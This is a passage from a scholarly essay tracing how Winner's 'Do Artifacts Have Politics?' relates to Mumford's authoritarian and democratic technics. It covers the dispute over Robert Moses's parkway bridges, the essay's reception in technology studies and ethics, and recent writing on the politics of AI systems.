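Winner thought the evidence showed that many large systems are highly compatible with central, hierarchical management, but he did not think it settled whether they require it. The pattern might come from hard-to-change properties of the systems themselves, or a ruling class might have imposed it for its own purposes. Chandler's railways show that one alternative, the small family firm, mostly failed, but not how a railway run by its workers would have done. Winner mentions car-assembly teams in Sweden and worker-managed plants in Yugoslavia, which people often cite as evidence that other arrangements can work, but he declines to settle the matter.

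Engels's argument has a similar gap. A steam engine may determine when everyone has to start work, but not who draws up the timetable or whether the workers can dismiss that person. The engine would run just as well in a mill with an elected manager. So Engels shows that the work needs coordination and discipline, but Mumford meant a good deal more than that by "authoritarian."

A system's requirements also depend on what people want from it. Winner remarked that a ship at sea may well need a single captain and an obedient crew, but a ship parked at the dock needs only a caretaker. Chandler's hierarchy may be necessary for moving freight quickly, safely and cheaply on a vast scale. A society that would accept slower or more expensive trains to give railway workers more say would face a different requirement. Winner saw this, and treated practical necessity as one moral claim to weigh against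 others, such as a worker's right to take part in decisions. It troubled him that the reply "that's no way to run a railroad" now tends to end the discussion.

*Critical Constructivism*, an essay in the journal *Logos*, goes further. It rejects any attempt to deduce social consequences from a technology that supposedly can develop in only one way, because alternative designs exist. This is a fair warning, but it does not help much with a particular machine until somebody describes the alternative, and it is hard to think of one for the atom bomb. An elected assembly could decide whether to own bombs, but it could hardly vote on each step of guarding and firing them if it wanted them to detonate reliably on command and never otherwise.

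Hayes's claim about nuclear power looks wrong, since France has since come to rely on reactors for most of its electricity without becoming totalitarian. Winner makes a milder claim. Ayres had written that once recycling began and theft became a real risk, the case for infringing people's rights would "seem compelling". Winner grants that nothing is "required" in an absolute sense in a world of systems that people make and maintain, but he argues that once the plants are running, people naturally reason this way and dismiss anyone who resists as a dreamer. This is easier to defend than strict necessity, but like reverse adaptation, it is a prediction about what people will find persuasive, and a country could still reject the argument.

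### The dispute over Moses's bridges

Winner took the bridge story from *The Power Broker* (1974), Robert Caro's biography of Moses. Caro's sources were Sidney Shapiro, one of Moses's engineers, and Lee Koppelman, a regional planner. Shapiro said that Moses had told him to build the bridges too low for buses. Koppelman noticed how low they were while driving, bought a yardstick and measured one at eleven feet at the curb. Joerges could find no other source for Moses's intention. Winner could have drawn a different case against Moses from Mumford, who was among the writers who described how Moses sacrificed working neighbourhoods to the car. Winner mentions neither this criticism nor Moses's saying "Those who can, build", which Joerges says was aimed at Mumford in particular.

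Joerges argues that the bridges had no buses to stop, because the rules already barred buses, lorries and other commercial vehicles from American parkways, which planners thought of as long parks with a pleasure drive through them. He knew of one apparent exception, the parkway from Washington to Mount Vernon, which admitted buses after a long debate. People could also reach the Long Island beaches by ordinary roads, and engineers told Joerges that higher bridges would have been expensive. He calls Moses "an undemocratic scoundrel" and a "structural racist", but says that Moses never pursued explicitly racist schemes.

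Steve Woolgar and Geoff Cooper replied in the same issue of *Social Studies of Science* and printed a bus timetable for Jones Beach. Berry (2015) recalled on a mailing list for historians of computing that they had discussed with the editor publishing the timetable alone, as "the shortest definitive refutation ever published". But they called the story a form of urban legend and thought that no telling of it, including Joerges's, could be final. In *Scams Cannot be Busted*, Joerges (1999) answered that he had never offered a definitive version. He had wanted teachers to handle such parables with care, and he doubted Winner's view of artefacts in general.

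City Journal's *A Bridge Too Far* cites a timetable from the summer of 1937 with daily services from Flushing, so buses certainly reached the beach. Caro had not denied this. In a passage reproduced in NYC Urbanism's *Robert Moses' Low Parkway Bridges*, he says that buses had to take local roads, making the trip "discouragingly long and arduous", and that Black groups found it very hard to get permits for chartered buses. Winner, too, wrote only that the bridges limited access to the beach. The timetable refutes the cruder claim, found in later retellings, that the parkways were the only way there.

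Thomas Campanella, a historian of city planning at Cornell, always had doubts about the story, and in 2017 he checked the bridge clearances. Planetizen's *Robert Moses, Robert Caro Back in the News* reports that he compared the 20 original bridges and overpasses on Moses's Southern State Parkway with 20 on other parkways of the time, and found Moses's substantially lower. NYC Urbanism gives his average clearance for the eastbound side as 107.6 inches, just under nine feet, with four bridges below eight feet. Campanella agreed with Joerges that all the early parkways excluded commercial traffic, and he thought the ban had nothing to do with race.

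His measurements are good evidence against the claim that Moses merely built as others did, but they do not show why he built lower. History News Network quotes the Columbia historian Kenneth Jackson as writing that "Caro is wrong" and that Arnold Vollmer, the landscape architect in charge of the bridges' design, had put the height down to cost. Lower bridges are presumably cheaper, so the measurements fit Vollmer's explanation about as well as Shapiro's. NYC Urbanism thinks that Moses probably gave the order, partly because he also kept a railway branch away from Jones Beach. That is plausible, though it rests largely on one engineer's memory. The existing ban on buses would not have made such an order pointless, because a later official could lift the ban far more easily than raise the bridges.

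Winner still repeats the story of Moses's bridges in *A Baleia e o Reator* (the preface to the second edition of *The Whale and the Reactor*), citing Koppelman, but he puts the bridges over the Long Island Expressway, a separate road that Moses built alongside the parkways. In 1993 he had answered an earlier criticism from Woolgar at the end of an article that, according to AcaWiki's *Upon opening the black box and finding it empty*, accused social constructivists of neglecting moral questions. The following year he told Joerges in conversation, "I am not interested in theories, I am interested in moral issues." That answer does not help him much, because a moral judgement on Moses depends on what Moses did.

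If the bridge story is false, Winner loses his clearest example of a structure built to carry out somebody's social purpose. Joerges calls it the only immediately plausible example, but he overlooks the broad Paris streets that, on Winner's account, Baron Haussmann built at Louis Napoleon's direction to prevent street fighting. McCormick's machines are a weaker example because he used them against the union but did not design them for that purpose. Winner's examples of the harvester and the inaccessible buildings do not depend on anyone's intentions. Neither do his examples of the bomb, the railways and plutonium, which come from the part of the essay that takes up Mumford. James Sumner, in the same discussion as Berry, pointed out that the bridges fill only three paragraphs, and he thought the argument about nuclear power was a stronger answer to the question in Winner's title.

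## How did the argument enter technology studies and ethics, and did Mumford go with it?

Winner published "Do Artifacts Have Politics?" in *Daedalus*, the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. Five years later the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Judy Wajcman made it the first chapter of *The Social Shaping of Technology* (1985), a collection for students on how society affects machines, from Edison's light bulb to missiles and refrigerators. Pittinsky (2019), in *The Social Shaping of Technology (SST)*, credits them with coining the phrase in their title.

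Winner's essay was a slightly odd way to open a book whose editors were attacking technological determinism, because he writes mostly about what technology does to society. The editors retell the historian Lynn White's argument that the stirrup produced feudalism, since it let a mounted warrior strike hard without falling off, and only a landed elite could afford the horses, armour and training. They reply that the stirrup had no such effect in Anglo-Saxon England. But they did not want readers to conclude that technology has no effects, so they included Winner's essay.

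MacKenzie and Wajcman summarize Winner selectively. They concede that it may be a mistake to think technologies *require* particular social relations, and they rest his case on the weaker claim that some technologies suit some relations better than others. Winner had brought Mumford back into the essay to discuss the stronger claim, but their summary mentions neither Mumford nor his two kinds of technics. The reprint covers the full page range of the *Daedalus* article, so anyone who read on presumably met Mumford in the second paragraph. Although the editors use Winner as a corrective in their introduction, they also cite *Autonomous Technology* there, together with Ellul, for the idea that technology follows its own logic, which is a view they want to correct.

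Winner's essay stayed at the front of the second edition. In their new *Introductory essay*, MacKenzie and Wajcman (1999) add that his warning about plutonium may have been wrong, because uranium had not run out and the modest amount of recycling so far had not taken away anyone's civil liberties. They still thought the general form of the argument deserved attention.

Mumford appears separately in that introduction, in a passage on the state. MacKenzie and Wajcman quote his 1964 essay on forced labour and human-powered machines as a classic account of how rulers have sponsored vast technical projects, before turning to nuclear power, jet airliners and electronics. They do not connect the passage with Winner or mention democratic technics. Their use of Mumford still fits his thinking, because he thought that kingship came before the machine it assembled. His work therefore supports the case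 for the social shaping of technology better than Winner's does.

### The Whale and the Reactor

Winner revised "Do Artifacts Have Politics?" as the second of ten chapters in *The Whale and the Reactor* (Winner, 1986), but he barely changed what he had written about Mumford. The chapter still opens with Mumford's two kinds of technics and returns to him at the same point as before.

The chapters around it show more clearly how far Winner had moved. In the first, "Technologies as Forms of Life", he takes his main idea from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who held that words get their meaning from the ways of living in which people use them. Winner argues that technologies change what people do and what they expect of one another, so people do not simply pick them up and put them down again. He tells of a student who came to say that his term paper had "crashed". Winner assumed that the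 argument had collapsed, but the paper was on a shared computer that had stopped working, and the student was asking him to accept a new kind of excuse.

That chapter begins with John Glenn in orbit in 1962. Glenn had spent so long in simulators that the real view of the earth seemed familiar, and he could not feel the awe the occasion demanded. Mumford had used the same flight as a symbol in 1964, but Winner takes his version from the writer Tom Wolfe and does not mention Mumford's. Mumford and Winner drew nearly opposite lessons from the flight. In Mumford's account the astronaut can take back control, while in Winner's account manual controls would not have helped, because the training had already changed what Glenn could feel.

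The book's index lists five pages for Mumford, two for Ellul and none for the megamachine. It misses at least one page on Mumford, but these counts roughly reflect how much the book discusses each. Winner complains that philosophers have written little of lasting value about technology, and names Marx and Martin Heidegger as the exceptions. He cites Mumford's *The Pentagon of Power* in a note to the chapter on appropriate technology, a 1970s movement that hoped to reform society by changing its tools. The same note cites books by Ellul, Marcuse, Paul Goodman and Theodore Roszak.

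Democratic technics would seem to belong in the next chapter, on decentralisation, but its notes cite Kropotkin, Goodman, Murray Bookchin and G. D. H. Cole rather than Mumford. Winner calls decentralisation "a very slippery concept" and wonders how it can matter in a society so thoroughly built around central systems. In 1977 he had raised much the same difficulty about Mumford's crafts.

### In the classroom

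Not every course copy of Winner's essay is complete. An anthology typeset in 2009 reprints the 1986 chapter without its opening discussion of Mumford, Hayes and the people who expected each new invention to save democracy. It keeps Winner's later sentence on what is at stake in Mumford's talk of two traditions. A student using this version learns that Mumford distinguished authoritarian from democratic technology, but not how he compared their strengths. The argument reads well without the missing paragraphs, which suggests that Winner uses Mumford more to introduce it than to support it. Other course copies of both the revised chapter and the original article keep the opening.

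The essay also moved from sociology towards ethics. *Technology and Society*, a textbook edited by Deborah Johnson and Jameson Wetmore, places it first in a part called "Technology and Values". The previous part covers the sociologists of technology, among them Trevor Pinch, Wiebe Bijker and Bruno Latour, and Winner had by then quarrelled with some of them.

### The quarrel with social constructivism

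Pinch and Bijker set out their approach in 1984, borrowing from sociologists who studied how scientists settle on a fact. They first identify the *relevant social groups*, whose members share an understanding of a device. They then show that these groups understand the device differently from one another, which they call *interpretative flexibility*. Finally, they trace how the disagreement ends and one design comes to seem the obvious one.

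Their best-known case is the bicycle. Athletic young men saw the high-wheeled bicycle of the 1870s as fast and daring, while many women and older men saw it as a machine they were likely to fall off. When the air-filled tyre appeared, its makers offered it as a way to reduce vibration. Racing cyclists did not mind vibration and thought the tyre ugly, but they accepted it as a way to go faster once riders using it began to win races. On this account, saying that the modern bicycle won because it was better explains little, since the groups disagreed about what a better bicycle was.

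Bijker later wrote that "machines 'work' because they have been accepted by relevant social groups". MacKenzie and Wajcman, who quote the remark, think it gives too little weight to the material world. Bijker's claim also leaves very little room for inherently political technologies, because if even working depends on what people accept, a machine can hardly require a chain of command by its own nature. The atom bomb is a difficult case for this view, since the physical effects of its explosion do not depend on whether groups agree about what the bomb means.

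Winner had anticipated some of this in the essay, where he described a "social determination of technology", the view that only the surrounding social or economic system matters. He thought this view was a useful corrective to determinism, but that it comforted social scientists because it meant they had nothing new to learn from machines. He offered his own theory as a complement to it. He was less conciliatory in 1991, when he closed a conference of the Society for Philosophy and Technology in Puerto Rico with an attack on constructivism. Aibar (1996), in *The Evaluative Relevance of Social Studies of Technology*, called the address "very interesting and somewhat provocative".

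Winner's article "Upon Opening the Black Box and Finding It Empty" followed in 1993. Engineers call a device a black box when they know what goes in and what comes out but ignore what happens inside. Winner granted that constructivists had opened the box and described its contents carefully, but he complained that they explained how a technology arose and then lost interest in what it did to people. He also said they studied the groups who helped shape a technology and missed those whom nobody had consulted. He argued that they focused so closely on the participants' immediate aims that they overlooked deeper economic and cultural patterns, which might have set the range of choices in advance. He thought their method gave them no way to judge one technology better or worse than another.

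The charge about excluded groups has held up best. Bijker's rule was to look for every group that historical documents mention in connection with a device. MacKenzie and Wajcman concede that this can miss women, ethnic minorities and manual workers, who may have been shut out so completely that the documents never mention them, and that they have no formula for dealing with the problem. In the case of the tomato harvester, a historian working from the university's research files would find engineers, plant breeders and growers, but might find no mention of the pickers before their lawyers sued.

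His complaint about deeper patterns is harder to settle, because small local causes sometimes explain a design very well. MacKenzie and Wajcman give an example from Eda Kranakis's study of two suspension bridges. James Finley, an American who wanted to sell licences for his patent, chose a ratio of sag to span that made the calculations easy for local craftsmen. Claude-Louis Navier, a French state engineer, designed his bridge to show off the mathematics on which his promotion depended. Both choices can be understood without a theory of capitalism or the megamachine. But MacKenzie and Wajcman trace the French state's preference for mathematical engineers to the struggles of the Revolution, so the local explanation leads back to a larger one.

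Mark Elam replied to Winner in the same journal in 1994 with "Anti Anticonstructivism or Laying the Fears of a Langdon Winner to Rest", and Winner published an answer alongside it. Elam's title plays on an essay by the anthropologist Clifford Geertz, who had attacked the fear of relativism without quite defending relativism. Constructivists can fairly say that their method does not forbid moral judgement, and that showing people once had a choice is useful to anyone who wants to reopen it. But Winner wanted a theory for judging which choice would have been better, which their method does not provide.

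Other philosophers saw less need to take sides. Brey, in *Social Constructivism for Philosophers of Technology*, contrasts Winner's criticism with the work of Andrew Feenberg, who tried to bring constructivist ideas into the philosophy of technology. Among the sociologists, MacKenzie and Wajcman also changed their position, admitting that in 1985 they had thought mainly of society's influence on artefacts and neglected artefacts' influence on society.

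### From criticism to design

Richard Sclove, whom Winner thanks in the 1986 book for his companionship and ideas, turned the argument into nine provisional criteria for technologies in *Democracy and Technology* (1995). He treats technologies as part of a society's structure, much like its laws, and concludes that citizens ought to have a say in them. Under his criteria, a community should, among other things, avoid technologies that establish authoritarian relations, seek ones that let disadvantaged people take part in public life, and keep harmful effects within the area whose voters can do something about them.

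Sclove opens with Ibieca, a village in north-eastern Spain that got running water in the early 1970s. Families no longer had to fetch water from the fountain, and as they bought washing machines, the women stopped meeting at the public washbasin, where they had scrubbed clothes and talked over village affairs. Nobody had intended this or voted on it. Sclove thinks the villagers could have asked what the fountain did for them besides supplying water, and perhaps found another way to preserve that, though he does not say they should have gone without pipes. His criteria would have led them to ask this question, but they provide no way to weigh conversation against an hour of hauling water, and the women who did the scrubbing might well have chosen the pipes.

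Of the later lines of work, only Sclove's takes up Mumford's contrast directly. Sclove wants to distinguish authoritarian technologies from democratic ones, and he shares Mumford's preference for local self-reliance. Unlike Mumford, he calls for a mixture of local and larger systems and looks for the politics of very ordinary things. He remarks, for example, that a Western sofa with separate cushions marks out a private space for each sitter, while a Japanese futon does not.

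Research on values in design mostly follows the first half of Winner's essay, about devices that settle an issue through a detail of their construction. Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum applied this kind of analysis to software in "Bias in Computer Systems" (1996). They call a system biased if it systematically and unfairly discriminates against some people in favour of others. The bias may exist in society before anyone writes the program, come from a technical limit, or appear later, when people use the system in circumstances its designers did not foresee.

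One of their cases is the software travel agents used to book flights. It ranked trips on a single airline above trips that involved a change of airline, and agents mostly booked from the first screen. A foreign carrier that relied on an American partner for the domestic leg could therefore lose passengers to a less convenient flight. The example is easier to check than Moses's bridges, because the ranking rule has the same effect whatever its designers intended, and it is also much easier to fix. Friedman and others went on to develop methods for considering values while a system is being designed. These methods are useful in practice, but they usually assume that the system will be built. Winner had also wanted people to ask whether to build it at all, and Mumford's worry about all the systems taken together hardly comes up.

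The Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek moves further from questions of power. He adapts Winner's title for a chapter of *Moralizing Technology* (2011), "Do Artifacts Have Morality?" Verbeek builds on Latour and on the American philosopher Don Ihde, and argues that technologies help shape how people see the world and act in it. The usual example, from Latour, is the heavy weight on a hotel key, which gets guests to leave the key at the desk when polite requests fail.

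Verbeek's main case is the ultrasound scan in pregnancy. The image shows the fetus as if it were separate from the mother's body, and measurements such as the thickness of the skin at the neck present it as a possible patient. Parents now have to make a choice that earlier parents never faced, even if they refuse the scan. Verbeek holds that the machine changes what the parents are deciding, though it does not decide for them, and that designers therefore share some responsibility for the decision.

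This account is subtler than Winner's about individual experience but weaker on who gains or loses. Verbeek also opposed older philosophers, chiefly Heidegger and Karl Jaspers, who wrote about technology as one great force and paid little attention to particular devices. Mumford's megamachine belongs to that older approach, so it is of little use in an ethics that starts from a scanner or a hotel key.

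### Winner on his predecessors

Winner returned to Mumford in 2010, when he wrote a new foreword for the University of Chicago Press reissue of *Technics and Civilization*. The publisher presents the book as an argument that moral, economic and political choices, not machines, made the industrial economy. Winner could endorse that argument with few reservations, but the book dates from 1934, thirty years before Mumford's essay on authoritarian and democratic technics.

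A blog post at The New Atlantis complains that *The Whale and the Reactor* cites Mumford and Ellul "rarely and briefly", then mentions the foreword. In what the post calls a first impression, the writer thought that Winner relied too heavily on Wittgenstein and wondered how different the book would have been if he had taken these predecessors more seriously. The index confirms that the 1986 book cites them little, but the criticism is less fair to Winner himself, who had argued with both men's ideas at length nine years earlier and whose notes refer readers to *Autonomous Technology* for an account of that tradition.

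In the preface to the second edition of *The Whale and the Reactor*, Winner (2020) says that the question "Do artifacts have politics?" was never new. He lists eleven people who had asked good questions about technology and politics, from Robert Owen and Marx to Ellul, Noble and Sclove. Mumford is fourth on the list and gets no special credit. Winner's oldest example is now the walls that joined Athens to its port, which Sparta wanted removed because they would tip the balance of power in a war.

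In the preface, Winner also restates his main idea by calling artefacts "constitutional phenomena", meaning that devices, institutions and civic habits together make up the way a society lives, much as a constitution does. This develops his own thought more than Mumford's, since he had compared technology to legislation in 1977. He sounds closer to Mumford when he writes that technological innovation and oligarchy have come to look like "fraternal twins".

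### Artificial intelligence

In his preface, Winner mentions algorithms and artificial intelligence among the places where people now look for political artefacts, and writers on these subjects still cite him. *The Democratic Ontology Deficit* (2026), which argues that AI systems fail to represent what democracy requires, cites the 1980 essay along with Benjamin Barber's *Strong Democracy*. *Working towards a dialectical understanding of the political ideology within technological projects* (2026) has a wider subject. Its seven references include Winner's essay, as reprinted in *Computer Ethics*, but nothing by Mumford. In *Political sense-making in "individual" human-technology-world relations*, Longo and Kudina (2026), who work in the same tradition as Verbeek, discuss autobiographies written by language models. They argue that the politics of such a system lies partly in how people interpret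 themselves and one another through it, so examining its inner workings would not reveal all of its politics.

*From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) bears more directly on Mumford's contrast. It treats authoritarianism as a set of practices that can occur under any kind of government, and examines AI systems used for purposes such as surveillance and predictive policing. It finds that fragmented systems support these practices as centralised ones do, and escape oversight because they are so dispersed. Mumford would not have called these systems democratic technics, since the people they monitor do not direct them. But he expected authoritarian technics to have a centre, and a citizen who wants to challenge a fragmented system may not find one. The study relies on public information about systems that are often secret, so it is stronger evidence that fragmented systems support authoritarian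 practices than of how often they do.
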